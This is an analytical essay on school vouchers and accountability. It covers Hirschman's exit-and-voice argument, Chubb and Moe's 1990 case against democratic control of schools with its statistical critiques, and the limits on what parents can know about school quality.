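When a shop raises its prices, it first loses the customers who barely thought the product worth buying. When quality falls, the customers who care most about quality lose the most. If the only alternatives are cheaper and worse, these customers stay, and some fight for improvement. But if a better alternative exists at a higher price, they are the most willing to pay for it.

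Suppose Hillcrest, a private religious school near Elm Street, charges $10,000 a year. Its mathematics teaching used to be no better than Elm Street's, so only families who wanted a religious education paid the fee. Now its teaching is clearly better. A keen family values the difference at $12,000, a middling family at $7,000 and a less interested family at $4,000. Only the keen family will pay the fee, so Elm Street loses the parents who would have organised the protest meeting. Hirschman describes such parents as those "who might otherwise have fought deterioration", in a passage Magness quotes in *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*. The legal scholar James Liebman later used this argument against school choice.

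It would matter less if the lost revenue pushed the school to improve. Hirschman's argument therefore also requires a public provider that is barely affected by the loss. He got the idea in Nigeria, where he was advising on the national railways. According to Labaree, competition from lorries should have made the railways more efficient but seemed to make them less so. The most demanding customers sent their goods by road and stopped complaining, which left the railways' managers with less work and fewer critics. Because the railways were a government agency, they didn't lose a corresponding amount of public money.

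Labaree thinks that public schools can end up in the same position, because a district's funding may not fall in proportion to the pupils it loses. Suppose that 60 keen families leave Elm Street but the school loses only $2,000 for each, because most of its money doesn't depend on enrolment. Its budget falls by $120,000, or 3%, which is too little to make the principal react. The principal also gets fewer complaints, and the school has about $11,400 for each of the remaining 340 pupils instead of $10,000.

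Labaree sorts organisations by what they respond to and by what their unhappy customers do:

| | Unhappy customers mostly leave | Unhappy customers mostly complain |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers respond to lost customers** | A competitive firm, which improves | A near-monopoly such as Comcast, which can ignore complaints |
| **Managers respond to complaints** | The Nigerian railways or a public school, which can ignore departures | A public body whose users stay and fight, which improves |

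Vouchers are meant to make public schools more like competitive firms. Labaree would rather get unhappy parents to stay and complain. Since a liberal democracy can't ban private schools, he suggests funding public schools well enough that few parents have a reason to leave. This could keep the most engaged parents in the school, but each of them would still rather somebody else did the complaining.

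### What a full-cost voucher changes

Hirschman's worry applies where private schools charge fees and public schools are free. A voucher reduces the fee parents pay, and the effect depends on the size of the reduction.

| Value of Hillcrest's better teaching to the family | No voucher | $5,000 voucher | $10,000 voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| $7,000 | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |
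| $4,000 | Stays | Stays | Leaves |

A $5,000 voucher makes Hirschman's problem worse because the middling family leaves along with the keen one, and Elm Street keeps only the family that cares least. A full-cost voucher removes the price difference, so even the least interested family has a reason to go, and those who leave are no longer just the people who care most about teaching. However, many actual vouchers, including most of Indiana's, are closer to the middle column.

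Even with a full-cost voucher, the families who leave wouldn't be a random sample. Hillcrest may have only 60 places, and parents who follow schools closely will apply first. The fee had also kept some parents at Elm Street who cared a great deal about teaching but couldn't afford to leave. A full-cost voucher lets them go, which is good for their children, but Elm Street loses some of its best remaining campaigners.

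How much money the school loses when pupils leave depends on how the state funds schools. If the full $10,000 goes with each child, Elm Street loses 15% of its budget when 60 pupils leave, and the principal reacts. But a state could pay for vouchers from a separate fund and protect the public schools' budgets. Politicians might prefer this because it upsets fewer people. By Hirschman's reasoning, it would be the worst way to design a voucher, since the keenest parents could leave more easily and the school would have little reason to respond.

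A full-cost voucher combined with a full loss of funding therefore answers much of Hirschman's objection. The parents' departure pressures the principal in place of their complaints, although the principal still has to guess what went wrong. The combination also raises the risk that too many families leave at once. With the thresholds used here, Elm Street closes if it loses 101 pupils.

Many keen parents have already left failing schools without vouchers, by moving house, so critics of vouchers should not assume that every committed parent would otherwise stay. The extra damage vouchers do to voice comes from the parents who would leave with a voucher but wouldn't otherwise have moved house or paid private school fees.

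Hirschman's argument also assumes that the parents who complain most want better teaching for everyone. The economic historian Phillip Magness describes a case in which they wanted segregation. In 1959 Virginia was debating tuition grants that white parents could have used at all-white private schools, while courts were ordering Charlottesville to desegregate its public ones. John S. Battle Jr., the segregationist attorney for the city's school system, urged white parents to reject the grants and stay because he feared that black children would take the places white children left. Magness argues that if the segregationists had gone, the public schools would have lost the main voices against integration and begun to admit more black pupils.

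He may be right about the public schools, but the grants would have spent public money on segregated private ones. Such schools lasted in Virginia for at least another decade anyway. Still, the example shows that losing vocal parents isn't always bad for the other pupils. In a less extreme case, one respondent to Currie-Knight, a parent in Washington, D.C., complains that well-off families fight to keep poorer children outside the boundaries of their neighbourhood schools.

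### When every school has the same fault

Hirschman also described a situation in which many customers leave and no firm learns anything from it. He called this "competition as collusive behavior".

Suppose a town has three schools with 400 pupils each, and all three use the same bad mathematics textbook. Every year 40 frustrated families leave each school, and 20 of them go to each of the other two. Each school loses 40 pupils and gains 40, so its revenue doesn't change. A tenth of the town's families switch schools each year, but no principal has a financial reason to replace the textbook.

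If those 120 families had been unable to switch schools, they might have gone to the school board together. Instead they spend their energy looking for a better school that doesn't exist. This can happen without the principals conspiring, although Klein adds that firms may tacitly pass their most troublesome customers back and forth. Schoppa gives the example of three carmakers that all sell unsafe cars. Buyers who switch between them won't make the cars safer, and companies that only watch their sales may ignore safety campaigners too.

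A fourth school could buy a better textbook and attract the 120 restless families, so the fault will last only if something prevents this. It may be hard to open a new school, or all the schools may depend on the same teacher-training colleges. Parents may also be unable to tell which textbook is better, in which case the fourth school gains nothing by using it. This last obstacle is the most troubling for vouchers because it could persist even in a town with dozens of schools. AI companies whose models share a fault could escape correction in the same way.

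Existing schools could also learn more from departures than they do in the model. A principal who counts the 40 leavers separately from the 40 arrivals will see that something is wrong and can ask the leavers what it was, though a principal whose classrooms are full may not bother.

### When a threat to leave strengthens a complaint

Hirschman feared that easy exit would weaken voice. Some political scientists reply that voice has little power without the option of exit, because officials can ignore people who cannot leave.

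In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) make this case with a game between a government and a citizen. The government first takes something from the citizen, for example by cutting a service. The citizen can leave, complain or put up with it, and the government can respond to a complaint by restoring what it took or ignore it. In the model, the government gives way only if two conditions hold. The benefits of leaving must outweigh the drawbacks for the citizen, since otherwise the threat to leave is empty. The government must also value keeping the citizen more than what it would give back.

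Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to complain, because it could have moved its money abroad.

Suppose that better mathematics teachers would cost Elm Street $100,000 a year, and 20 middling families threaten to leave unless the principal hires them. Without vouchers, each family would have to pay Hillcrest $10,000 for an improvement it values at $7,000. The principal knows this and can ignore the threat. With full-cost vouchers the threat is credible, and losing the 20 families would cost the school $200,000, so hiring the teachers is cheaper. Five families couldn't achieve this, because losing them would cost only $50,000.

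The threat also fails if the school has a waiting list and can fill the empty places at once. A parent who is alone in threatening to leave may get only a favour, since the principal can easily move one child into a good teacher's class without improving teaching across the school. Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, distinguish such private complaints from voting and collective action. A right to leave makes private complaints more powerful, but improving a whole school usually requires parents to act together.

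Clark and colleagues leave out the difficulty of organising, which worried Hirschman. As Schoppa points out, their model considers only people who have already organised or would have no trouble doing so. The 20 families need somebody to bring them together, and the parent who could have done it may have left for Hillcrest last year.

The threat of exit also sets only a minimum on what the school must offer. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, the political scientist Gehlbach treats both leaving and taking part in decisions as costly. Leaders can prevent exit by choosing a policy that persuades members to stay, and members who have a voice get a share of what both sides save when nobody leaves. At Elm Street, a cheap tutor might be just enough to keep the families from leaving, while parents with a say in the decision might get the new teachers.

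The political theorist Mark Warren made a more democratic case for exit in *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), which Schoppa also discusses. Warren argues that in a large system, officials mostly hear from people with education, time and organisation, while those with few resources stay silent. If the state gave every family the means to leave, as a voucher does, officials would have a reason to find out what poorer families want. This is a good reply to the assumption that all parents who cannot leave will campaign for a better school. But it works only if officials would lose something when poorer families left, and school leaders might be glad to lose students who are expensive to teach.

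Some evidence suggests that people complain less where they have more alternatives. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, developed a model in which customers are more likely to use voice in markets dominated by a few firms, and tested it on tweets to major American airlines. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, studied complaints about local telephone service and found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture, although they also showed that in theory more competition could either raise or lower the number of complaints. These results are only suggestive for schools, because tweeting at an airline takes much less effort than changing how a school teaches mathematics. Fewer complaints could also achieve more if each came with a credible threat to leave.

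Schoppa thinks that vouchers could leave parents unable to put pressure on schools either by leaving or by protesting. Schools have to respond to the threat of leaving when it is very easy to leave. If leaving is impossible, people who are unhappy enough will organise, and officials learn from their protests even if the protesters can't remove those officials. In between, leaving is too hard for most families to make a credible threat, but the possibility of it still weakens efforts to organise. Many people then neither leave nor protest, an option that the political theorist Brian Barry had in 1974 accused Hirschman of overlooking. Schoppa expects many voucher systems to end up in this middle range, because young children can't travel far and most areas will have only a few schools to choose from.

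He offers this as theory and calls for experiments and observational studies to test it. The argument also depends on what options families have before they get a voucher. Parents who could move house or pay private fees are already in Schoppa's middle range, because leaving is possible but expensive. If a good private school nearby has room, a full-cost voucher could make their threats to leave credible for the first time. For a family with only one school within reach, a voucher changes very little, and complaining is still the only way to get better teaching.

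## Chubb and Moe's case against democratic control of schools

Hirschman assumed that a principal under enough pressure could find better teachers. The political scientists John Chubb and Terry Moe thought that many public school principals couldn't, however many pupils they lost, because the union contract, the district office and the state had already settled who would teach what, and how. Chubb and Moe (1990), in *Politics, Markets, and America's Schools*, blamed democratic control itself. Their argument has five links:

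1. Groups compete for authority over public schools, because whoever wins it can impose their preferences on everyone else.
2. The winners write detailed rules, to bind staff who disagree with them and opponents who may win later.
3. The rules reduce a school's autonomy, meaning the freedom of its principal and teachers to run it as they think best.
4. Schools with less autonomy are worse organised.
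5. Pupils in badly organised schools learn less.

Chubb and Moe argued for the first two links from theory and used surveys of several hundred high schools to support the rest. The school choice movement embraced the book partly because Friedman had offered no such evidence. EdChoice considers it a good candidate for the movement's most influential book.

### Why political winners write rules

Anyone who wins control of a school district can make all its schools teach what they want, and make other people pay for it. Unions, employers, taxpayers and campaigners for particular subjects all have reason to compete with parents for that control. *Are Data Enough?* (Glass and Matthews, 2022), a critical review that first appeared soon after the book, explains that Chubb and Moe expected parents to do badly because political contests favour organised groups and most parents aren't organised.

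The winners then face two problems, which Chubb and Moe (1990), in *Excerpts From New Brookings Institution Book on Schools*, call hierarchical control and political uncertainty. Hierarchical control is difficult in any large organisation, because the people at the top can't assume that the people at the bottom will do what they want. Political uncertainty comes from democracy, because today's winners may lose the next election, and their opponents will then inherit the powers the winners created.

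Imagine that candidates who favour arithmetic drill win the school board in Elm Street's district. Most of the teachers dislike drill, and the board can't watch every classroom, so it orders 40 minutes a day and makes teachers log each session. Its members expect to lose in four years, so they persuade the state legislature to make the drill compulsory. The next board prefers group projects but can't repeal the state requirement, so it adds a project requirement with its own log. Meanwhile the teachers' union, which no longer trusts any board, wins a contract that fills vacancies by seniority. When Elm Street's two good mathematics teachers retire, the principal has to replace them with the most senior applicants, and the required drill, projects and logs already take up most of the new teachers' day.

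Nobody in this story wanted bad mathematics teaching, and every rule made sense to the people who wrote it. Chubb and Moe call the result "insulation without discretion". Tenure and contracts protect teachers from politicians, but teachers still can't decide how to teach. Teaching is also hard to regulate, because a board can require 40 minutes of drill but not a clear explanation of fractions. Chubb and Moe thought only people in direct contact with pupils could judge its quality.

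Glass and Matthews point out, however, that many rules protect children from unfair treatment, particularly children with disabilities or from ethnic minorities. A principal who is free to build a team and choose pupils can also turn away a child who is expensive to teach. A survey can show that schools with fewer rules are better organised, but that finding doesn't identify which rules a decent school system could do without.

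### Why a market should leave schools freer

The owner of a private school also has to get teachers to do what the owner wants, so a market doesn't remove the problem of hierarchical control. But the owner doesn't have to worry about losing an election, and so has little reason to write rules that bind a successor. Parents who dislike arithmetic drill can move their children to another school instead of campaigning to ban it at this one. The families who remain want roughly the same things, so the owner can leave much to the teachers' judgement. An owner who meddles until the teaching suffers will lose pupils if parents notice the decline.

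Chubb and Moe (1988), in *Politics, Markets, and the Organization of Schools*, had already described public schools as subordinates in a political hierarchy and private schools as "largely autonomous actors". In 1990 they allowed for exceptions among both private and public schools. Some private schools belong to large systems, such as those of big-city Catholic dioceses. Some suburban and rural districts can manage with few administrators because they have only a few schools and their residents agree about what those schools should do. Bureaucracy therefore results from size and disagreement as well as from elections, and large organisations could also develop in a market.

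### The scholarship plan

Chubb and Moe wanted each state to attach a "scholarship" to every child and to let any group that met minimal requirements open a school and receive the money. The requirements would cover graduation, health and safety, and teachers' qualifications. Teachers would need only a bachelor's degree and no obvious problems in their history. Private schools, preferably including religious ones, could join and would then count as public schools. Public money would follow each child to a school the parents picked, as it does with a voucher, but Chubb and Moe insisted that the plan had "nothing to do with vouchers" because the participating schools would all be public.

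The money would go from a local Choice Office straight to the school. Friedman's plan let parents add their own money, but Chubb and Moe's did not, because they thought such additions would create too much inequality. A district's voters could instead tax themselves to raise every child's scholarship, and the state could contribute more in poor districts. Children with disabilities or from deprived families would bring larger scholarships, to give schools a reason to want them.

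Schools could select pupils by intelligence, motivation, behaviour or anything else that anti-discrimination law allowed, and could expel them as long as they didn't do so arbitrarily. Chubb and Moe called this freedom "absolutely crucial" because a school can't pursue a distinctive mission if outsiders impose pupils on it. Children without a place after two rounds of applications would get help finding one, and officials would assign any who still had none.

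Elm Street could continue under its elected board. But the board would have to pay for its superintendent and central office from the scholarships of children whose parents chose its schools, and it would have no authority over any other school in town.

Every school would answer to the state for following the law, meeting the conditions of its charter and disclosing certain information, but it would answer only to parents for the quality of its teaching. The book's version of the plan wouldn't require schools to publish test scores, although a condensed version in the magazine City Journal lists scores among the information the state must make sure they disclose. In a column republished by the Albert Shanker Institute, Albert Shanker, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, a union, accepted much of Chubb and Moe's diagnosis of bureaucracy, but he expected competing schools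 to lure parents with false claims and distorted data.

In the book's most notorious sentence, Chubb and Moe suggested that reformers consider the idea that "choice is a panacea", though they added that they didn't mean this too literally. They meant that choice would replace the institutions that decided things like class sizes and teacher pay, so it shouldn't be treated as one more reform on a list with smaller classes and better-paid teachers.

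### What the surveys measured

High School and Beyond, a federal survey, tested pupils in their second year of high school in 1980 and again in their final year in 1982, using the same 116 questions on reading, writing, vocabulary, mathematics and science. Chubb and Moe combined the scores with a survey, which they had helped to design, of principals and teachers at about half the schools. They reported having 400 or 500 schools, depending on the account, and more than 20,000 pupils, teachers and principals.

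Chubb and Moe measured autonomy by asking principals how much influence superintendents, central administrators and unions had over curriculum, teaching methods, hiring, dismissal and discipline. A separate index covered obstacles to hiring excellent teachers and getting rid of poor ones.

Chubb and Moe devised their own composite measure of "effective organisation". Liebman lists its ingredients in *Voice, Not Choice*, a review in the Yale Law Journal. Pupils said whether discipline was fair and effective. Teachers said whether they felt effective, cooperated with colleagues, understood the principal's goals and had influence over school policy. Principals rated their teachers and said how much they valued academic excellence. The composite also included homework, graduation requirements and teachers' freedom from paperwork. Some versions added the share of pupils taking academic rather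 than vocational or general courses.

Teachers' influence over policy and their freedom from paperwork are close to autonomy, so some of the relationship between autonomy and good organisation may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice, though different people supplied the answers.

In simple comparisons, 45% of ineffective schools faced above-average outside interference in staffing, compared with about 8% of effective ones. More than 90% of principals in effective schools said they chose between equally qualified transfer applicants by competence rather than seniority, while only 60% did in ineffective schools. But ineffective schools also had poorer and less able pupils, so Chubb and Moe ran regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the other measured factors constant.

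| Outcome | Factor that policy might change | Its share of the explained variance | Share due to pupils and families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in test score | Effective organisation | About a quarter | About three quarters |
| Effective organisation | Autonomy | About a quarter | Close to three quarters |
| Autonomy | Private control | 45–60% | 20–30% |

In the last row, a location outside a city accounts for another 20–25%. These are Liebman's readings of the book's results, and Chubb and Moe present the same findings more dramatically. They estimate that an otherwise average school would rank at the 24th percentile for organisation with a lot of bureaucracy and at the 81st with little. Changing from public to private would move a school from the middle of the second quartile to the middle of the top one. Good organisation, in turn, could add more than a year of learning over four years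 of high school.

### How 5% and a year of learning can both be right

The whole regression explains only about 5% of the variance in test-score gains, and organisation accounts for a quarter of that 5%, or a little over 1% of all the variance. This small share can be reconciled with an extra year of learning.

In a hypothetical example, half of all pupils attend well-organised schools and, on average, get 8 more questions right on the second test than on the first. The other half attend badly organised schools and improve by an average of 6. Gains vary far more between individual pupils than between the two kinds of school. In each kind, about two thirds of pupils have gains within 9 questions of the average, and some pupils do worse on the second test.

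Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each group's average is 1 question away from the overall average of 7, so the difference between schools contributes a variance of 1. The differences among pupils contribute 9 squared, or 81. Organisation therefore accounts for 1/82 of the total variance, or 1.2%.

The average pupil improves by 7 questions in two years, or 3.5 a year, so the well-organised schools' advantage of 2 questions equals more than half a year of learning. Over four years at the same rate, the advantage would be 4 questions, or about 1.1 years.

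The share of variance explained is small because knowing how well a school is organised hardly helps to predict how much a particular pupil will learn. Organisation can't explain any of the differences between classmates, for example, since they attend the same school. The difference in average learning between well and poorly organised schools can still be worthwhile, particularly if it applies to every pupil.

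As with the invented figures, a "year" of learning in the real ones was only a handful of questions. John Witte, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examined the analysis in an unpublished paper, and Shanker reported his findings in another column republished by the Albert Shanker Institute. Witte found that the average pupil had improved by only 6.6 questions. Chubb and Moe had converted a gap of 8 questions between high- and low-performing schools into 2.25 years, or about 3.6 questions a year.

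Critics also thought the gap itself was smaller than Chubb and Moe claimed. Chubb and Moe estimated that moving a pupil from a very badly organised school to a very well organised one would add half a year of learning. Witte estimated that it would add at most one correct answer, and more likely a quarter of one. Glass and Matthews calculated that pupils would gain about a month if their school moved from the 5th to the 95th percentile of organisation. All these estimates compare schools near the two extremes, and few real reforms would move a school that far. Chubb and Moe's full-year figure presumably also assumes that organisation matters as much in the first two years of high school, which fell mostly outside the period tested, as in the last two.

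Chubb and Moe (1991), in *A Response to Our Critics*, attribute the low explained variance to the test. The average pupil got 60 of the 116 questions right the first time, which left only 56 to show two more years of learning. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on each pupil's gain. If the luck is random, it lowers the share of variance that any regression can explain, but it doesn't make the estimated effect of organisation too high or too low on average.

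Chubb and Moe were right about the statistics. But Witte estimated that measurement error made up no more than 70% of the variation in gains. If so, at least 30% reflected real differences in learning, and a regression that explained 5% of the variation accounted for at most a sixth of those differences. The rest could have come from causes that Chubb and Moe hadn't measured. If any of these were correlated with good organisation, the estimate would be biased, and random error couldn't explain that bias.

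### No direct estimate for private schools

Chubb and Moe linked private control to autonomy, autonomy to organisation, and organisation to learning. Liebman noticed that they never reported whether comparable pupils learned more in private schools. Other researchers had examined this question using the same data, and found little or no difference once they accounted for pupils' earlier achievement, background and courses.

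This is hard to reconcile with a strong chain. If private control greatly improved organisation and organisation greatly improved learning, a study that ignored organisation should still find private school pupils learning noticeably more. The links might instead be weak. Liebman multiplied them and concluded that private control was at best "three-fifths of one-fourth of one-seventh" of the explained causes of learning, or about 2%. (The one-seventh comes from a version that excludes academic courses from organisation.) A study could easily miss an effect that small, but the effect would also be too small to justify rebuilding a school system.

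In their 1991 response, Chubb and Moe said that critics were attacking the least important part of the book. They argued that their main conclusions rested on the finding that politics produces bureaucracy, and that nobody had shown public schools to be as free from bureaucracy as private ones. They added that critics who doubted the importance of good organisation must be denying the value of clear goals, strong principals and professional teachers.

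The first point is fair but limited. Shanker agreed that bureaucracy was a serious problem, and Liebman accepted much of Chubb and Moe's criticism of it. But a critic can think that good principals matter greatly and still doubt that private control produces enough of them to affect learning. Liebman also notes that the promise of better results was the book's main reason for replacing elected control, so Chubb and Moe could hardly treat the test scores as a side issue.

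### Whether good results cause freedom

Officials may leave a school alone when its pupils do well and intervene when they do badly. Autonomy and learning would then go together even if autonomy did nothing to improve learning. The survey made this problem worse by asking for opinions. Liebman suspects that principals of successful schools credit themselves, while principals of failing ones blame the union and the central office. Similarly, teachers whose pupils learn quickly are more likely to feel effective and to get on with their colleagues, both of which raised a school's score for organisation.

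Pupils also took the second test before the staff survey of 1983–84, so Chubb and Moe measured their supposed cause after its effect. We therefore can't use the timing to establish which came first, but this doesn't defeat their argument, because a school's organisation probably changes slowly.

Chubb and Moe knew about the problem. In a passage quoted by Glass and Matthews, they write that they have no solution to it and that they "believe" the main influences run from control to organisation to learning. They tested part of it by checking whether pupils' achievement predicted how much bureaucracy a school had. Gains in achievement had only a small effect on general administrative control and none on control over staffing. Initial achievement and behaviour affected control over staffing but not general administrative control. Glass and Matthews also found an unexplained inconsistency: achievement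 predicted organisation when Chubb and Moe split schools into above and below average, but not when they used the full range of scores.

These results are some evidence against the idea that officials simply take over schools with weak pupils. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion about organisation, because even a principal with autonomy can have demoralised teachers if the pupils aren't learning.

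### Families who care more about school

Two families with the same income can differ a lot in how much they care about school. The one that cares more may check homework, talk about college, and pay for a private school or a home in an expensive suburb. If Chubb and Moe failed to measure this difference, they may have credited schools with gains that came from families.

Chubb and Moe thought they had largely dealt with family influence by taking account of each pupil's first test score, which should reflect that influence up to that point. Liebman answers that families still care after the tenth grade. The test score gains cover the last two years of high school, when some pupils start working for college admission while others lose interest or take part-time jobs.

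Liebman's argument is strongest on the courses pupils take. By including academic courses in "effective organisation", Chubb and Moe credited the school with a pupil's decision to take algebra rather than metalwork. A school can certainly influence this decision, and Liebman himself says that Catholic schools put all their pupils through the same programme. But an appendix to the book shows that pupils' ability, family status and parents' expectations together had three times as much influence on these choices as the school's organisation. When Liebman counted courses as a family influence instead of a school one, organisation's share of the explained variance fell from about 25% to 14%.

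In 1991 Chubb and Moe defended academic coursework as part of what a good school offers. They said they knew of no missing variable likely to explain differences in learning, and that none of their critics had suggested one. Liebman proposed parents' expectations about whether their children would go to college. The High School and Beyond survey covered these expectations, but Chubb and Moe had left the answers out of their analysis of test gains. Witte had found in the same survey that a mother's expectations were more closely related to pupils' past achievement than income or parents' education were.

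Shanker also repeated Witte's charge that Chubb and Moe had included too many elite private schools. They had a better answer to this one. They had weighted the sample to match the country's actual schools, so elite schools carried almost no weight. They had also repeated the first two regressions on public schools alone and reported virtually the same results. But Liebman found that school organisation's share of explained variance had fallen to 16% in the public schools, and pointed out that keen families also choose among public schools when they pick a suburb.

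Liebman then goes further than the evidence allows. He treats private control and suburban location as signs of family motivation, and by adding other such signs he attributes 90% of the explained variation in autonomy to motivation. But he has only relabelled the variables that Chubb and Moe called institutions, and the regressions don't show which label is right. Liebman also admits that the lack of a private school advantage in learning is as puzzling for his theory as for theirs, since pupils should learn more in schools full of motivated families. He suggests that academic courses reflect motivation better than private schooling does and so absorb its effect, which is plausible but unproven.

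### Liebman's account of where bureaucracy came from

Chubb and Moe tend to treat democracy and bureaucracy as one thing, because they think elections almost inevitably lead to rules. Liebman follows the sociologist Max Weber in placing bureaucracy between democracy and markets, as a third way to control an organisation. In his account, bureaucracy grew after the keenest parents had left the city schools, as in Hirschman's argument. Officials turned to rules because neither complaints nor lost revenue disciplined the schools.

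Contrary to the usual picture, he also argues that private schools do well because their parents complain, and that the threat of leaving has little to do with it. In his view, these parents have already found the best school they can, so they stay and argue with the head. A Catholic family unhappy with its parish school, for example, doesn't switch to a school of another religion the following year.

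Chubb and Moe's own figures give some support to the idea that schools can be run democratically without heavy bureaucracy. They estimate that moving a school out of a city would reduce administrative control by nearly three quartiles, while making it private would reduce it by a little over two, even though location explains less of the variance. Outside the cities, voters still elect the people who run public schools. If large, divided districts cause most of the trouble, a state could break them up and keep the elections. The number of American school districts had instead fallen from more than 100,000 in 1945 to fewer than 16,000 by 1990.

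Chubb and Moe thought such remedies wouldn't last. They expected officials who gave power away to take it back after the first embarrassing mistake, because voters would still hold them responsible. Shanker was more hopeful, and suggested putting schools under a mayor or having boards meet once a year so that the boards had less time to interfere. The surveys couldn't settle the disagreement because they mainly compared public schools with private ones, not different forms of democratic control. Manna and O'Hara (2005) accept Chubb and Moe's premise that nearly all public schools have the same basic form of government, but find that the lines of authority between governors, legislatures and education boards vary from state to state, with no dominant arrangement.

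Both sides claimed East Harlem's District 4 as an example. From 1974 its leaders let teachers create small schools with themes such as maritime studies or performing arts, and families chose among them. The share of pupils reading at or above grade level rose from 15.9% in 1973 to 62.6% in 1987. Chubb and Moe credited choice and the schools' freedom. Liebman credited the power that the plan gave teachers and parents, and open enrolment, which kept any school in the district from becoming a refuge for the keenest families. Because the district changed all these things at once, we can't tell which of them mattered. The case does show that officials under an elected system could allow schools a lot of autonomy, although Chubb and Moe point out that they had to bend or ignore many existing rules to do it.

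Liebman's own remedy was to make leaving harder and complaining more effective. He liked Chicago's new school councils, which could appoint principals and oversee budgets. Each council had six parents, two other residents, two teachers and the principal. He also suggested withdrawing tax exemptions from private schools and, if that failed, requiring nearly all children to attend public ones. He doesn't test the history he uses to justify this drastic remedy. He gives no figures showing that bureaucracy grew fastest where the most parents had left, and large districts might have produced the same rules if everyone had stayed.

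### Rules in school choice programmes

Liebman predicted that Chubb and Moe's plan would need much of the bureaucracy they wanted to abolish. The state would have to approve schools, set the scholarship for each kind of disadvantage, hear disputes about scholarships, catch parents making secret payments, run buses, check schools' claims about themselves and decide whether an expulsion was arbitrary. Chubb and Moe's own theory supports his prediction, because public money for private schools is also a prize, and groups that lose the argument over whether to spend it can fight over the conditions.

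Oregon's voters rejected a choice plan modelled on Chubb and Moe's, partly because it would have limited the state's power to regulate private schools. According to Liebman, by 1991 the drafters of a new version had already responded by adding controls on admissions, tuition, curriculum, testing and even religious practice.

EdChoice says that nearly 30 years passed before anything resembling Chubb and Moe's ideal began to emerge. Today's programmes differ from that ideal because they leave public schools under the same boards, contracts and state laws as before. Most American children still attend those schools, so the larger part of the plan, freeing public schools from their hierarchies, remains mostly untried.

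The programmes have added administration, including officials who check what parents buy with ESAs. But Chubb and Moe were worried about officials who tell principals whom to hire and how to teach, and a private school that has to submit invoices can still choose its own teachers.

The testing requirements in many programmes come closer to what Chubb and Moe feared, since a required test can influence what a school teaches. Charter schools also face political control before they open, as Alpha School found in Texas. To find out whether any of this has reduced autonomy in Chubb and Moe's sense, researchers would have to ask the principals of voucher and charter schools the same questions Chubb and Moe asked about hiring, dismissal and curriculum, and repeat them as the programmes aged.

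Supporters of choice have also learned to write rules that bind their opponents. Under the Treasury's rules for the federal scholarship credit, a governor who wants to put academic conditions on the money will have to change federal policy first. Chubb and Moe expected political winners to write binding rules like these. The current rules protect private schools' freedom, but a later administration could write rules that restrict it.

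## What parents can know about a school before and after choosing it

Market accountability works only if some parents notice when Elm Street's mathematics teaching gets worse. Friedman, like Chubb and Moe, trusted parents to notice. Economists have studied markets where buyers can't judge what they are buying, and how badly these markets work depends on what buyers can find out and when.

### Search, experience and credence

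In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which become clear only afterwards. The style of a dress is a search quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses wine as its example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge reliably even after using them. After a repair, a driver can tell that the car starts again but not whether it needed the new part.

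Schooling has qualities of all three kinds.

| Part of schooling | When a family can judge it | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance from home** | Before choosing | Search |
| **Safety** | Partly on a visit, mostly once the child attends | Mostly experience |
| **Teaching quality** | Clear explanations and sensible homework within months; how much more the child would have learned elsewhere, never directly | Experience and credence |
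| **Moral formation** | The school's creed and rules beforehand; its effect on the child's character, perhaps never | Mostly credence |
| **Adult outcomes** | Decades later, without knowing what the school contributed | Credence |

The line between what parents can and can't know about a school isn't sharp. Even safety is hard to judge if a bullied child says nothing at home, as may happen. Parents can pick a Catholic school for its creed, but if their daughter grows up kind, they can't tell whether she would have been kind anyway.

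### What enrolling a child reveals

Suppose a girl at Elm Street scores 50 out of 100 on a mathematics test in September and 62 on a similar test in June. Her parents know that she gained 12 points, but not whether she would have gained 6 or 18 at Hillcrest, the private school nearby, so they can't tell whether Hillcrest would have taught her better.

Hillcrest's results may mislead parents. If its pupils average 75 in June, it looks much better than Elm Street. But if they averaged 65 in September, they gained only 10 points, and most of the difference between the schools was there when they arrived. Even the gains may not be a fair comparison, because Hillcrest's pupils may get more help at home. A researcher with records of hundreds of similar pupils at both schools can try to estimate value added, the part of pupils' results that a school causes, but a parent has only one or a few children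 to judge from.

Changing schools is much harder than trying a different bottle of wine. Education Week (2020) describes how parents have to find reliable information, make sense of it, weigh their priorities and often apply to several schools, even public ones. The child then has to leave friends behind, and may have missed topics, such as fractions, that the new class covered last year.

The difficulties of switching can keep a family at a school it suspects is worse. Suppose the girl's parents think Hillcrest is equally likely to raise her score by 6 points or not at all, for an expected gain of 3 points. If they expect the disruption of moving to lower her score by 4 points, they will sensibly stay, and their decision will put no pressure on Elm Street to improve, even if Hillcrest is better.

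Parents also get much of their information from the school itself. Darby and Karni studied sellers who both diagnose a problem and get paid to fix it, as a mechanic does. A school similarly teaches a child and then reports on the child's progress. Most teachers report honestly, but a school that wants to keep its pupils has some reason to grade generously. A tutor paid from an ESA has the opposite temptation, to find that the child needs more tutoring.

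### How good schools could lose money

George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explains how good sellers can leave a market when buyers cannot see quality. His reasoning also applies to schools that charge fees.

In a hypothetical town, half the private schools are good and half are poor. A good school costs $11,000 per pupil to run, and parents would pay $13,000 for it if they could recognise it. A poor school costs $7,000 and is worth $8,000 to them. Because parents can't tell the schools apart, they will pay no more than the average value, which is $10,500. The good schools lose $500 on every pupil, so they close or cut their spending on teaching. When parents eventually realise that only poor schools remain, they will pay no more than $8,000. The town has lost schools that were worth $2,000 more per pupil to parents than they cost to run.

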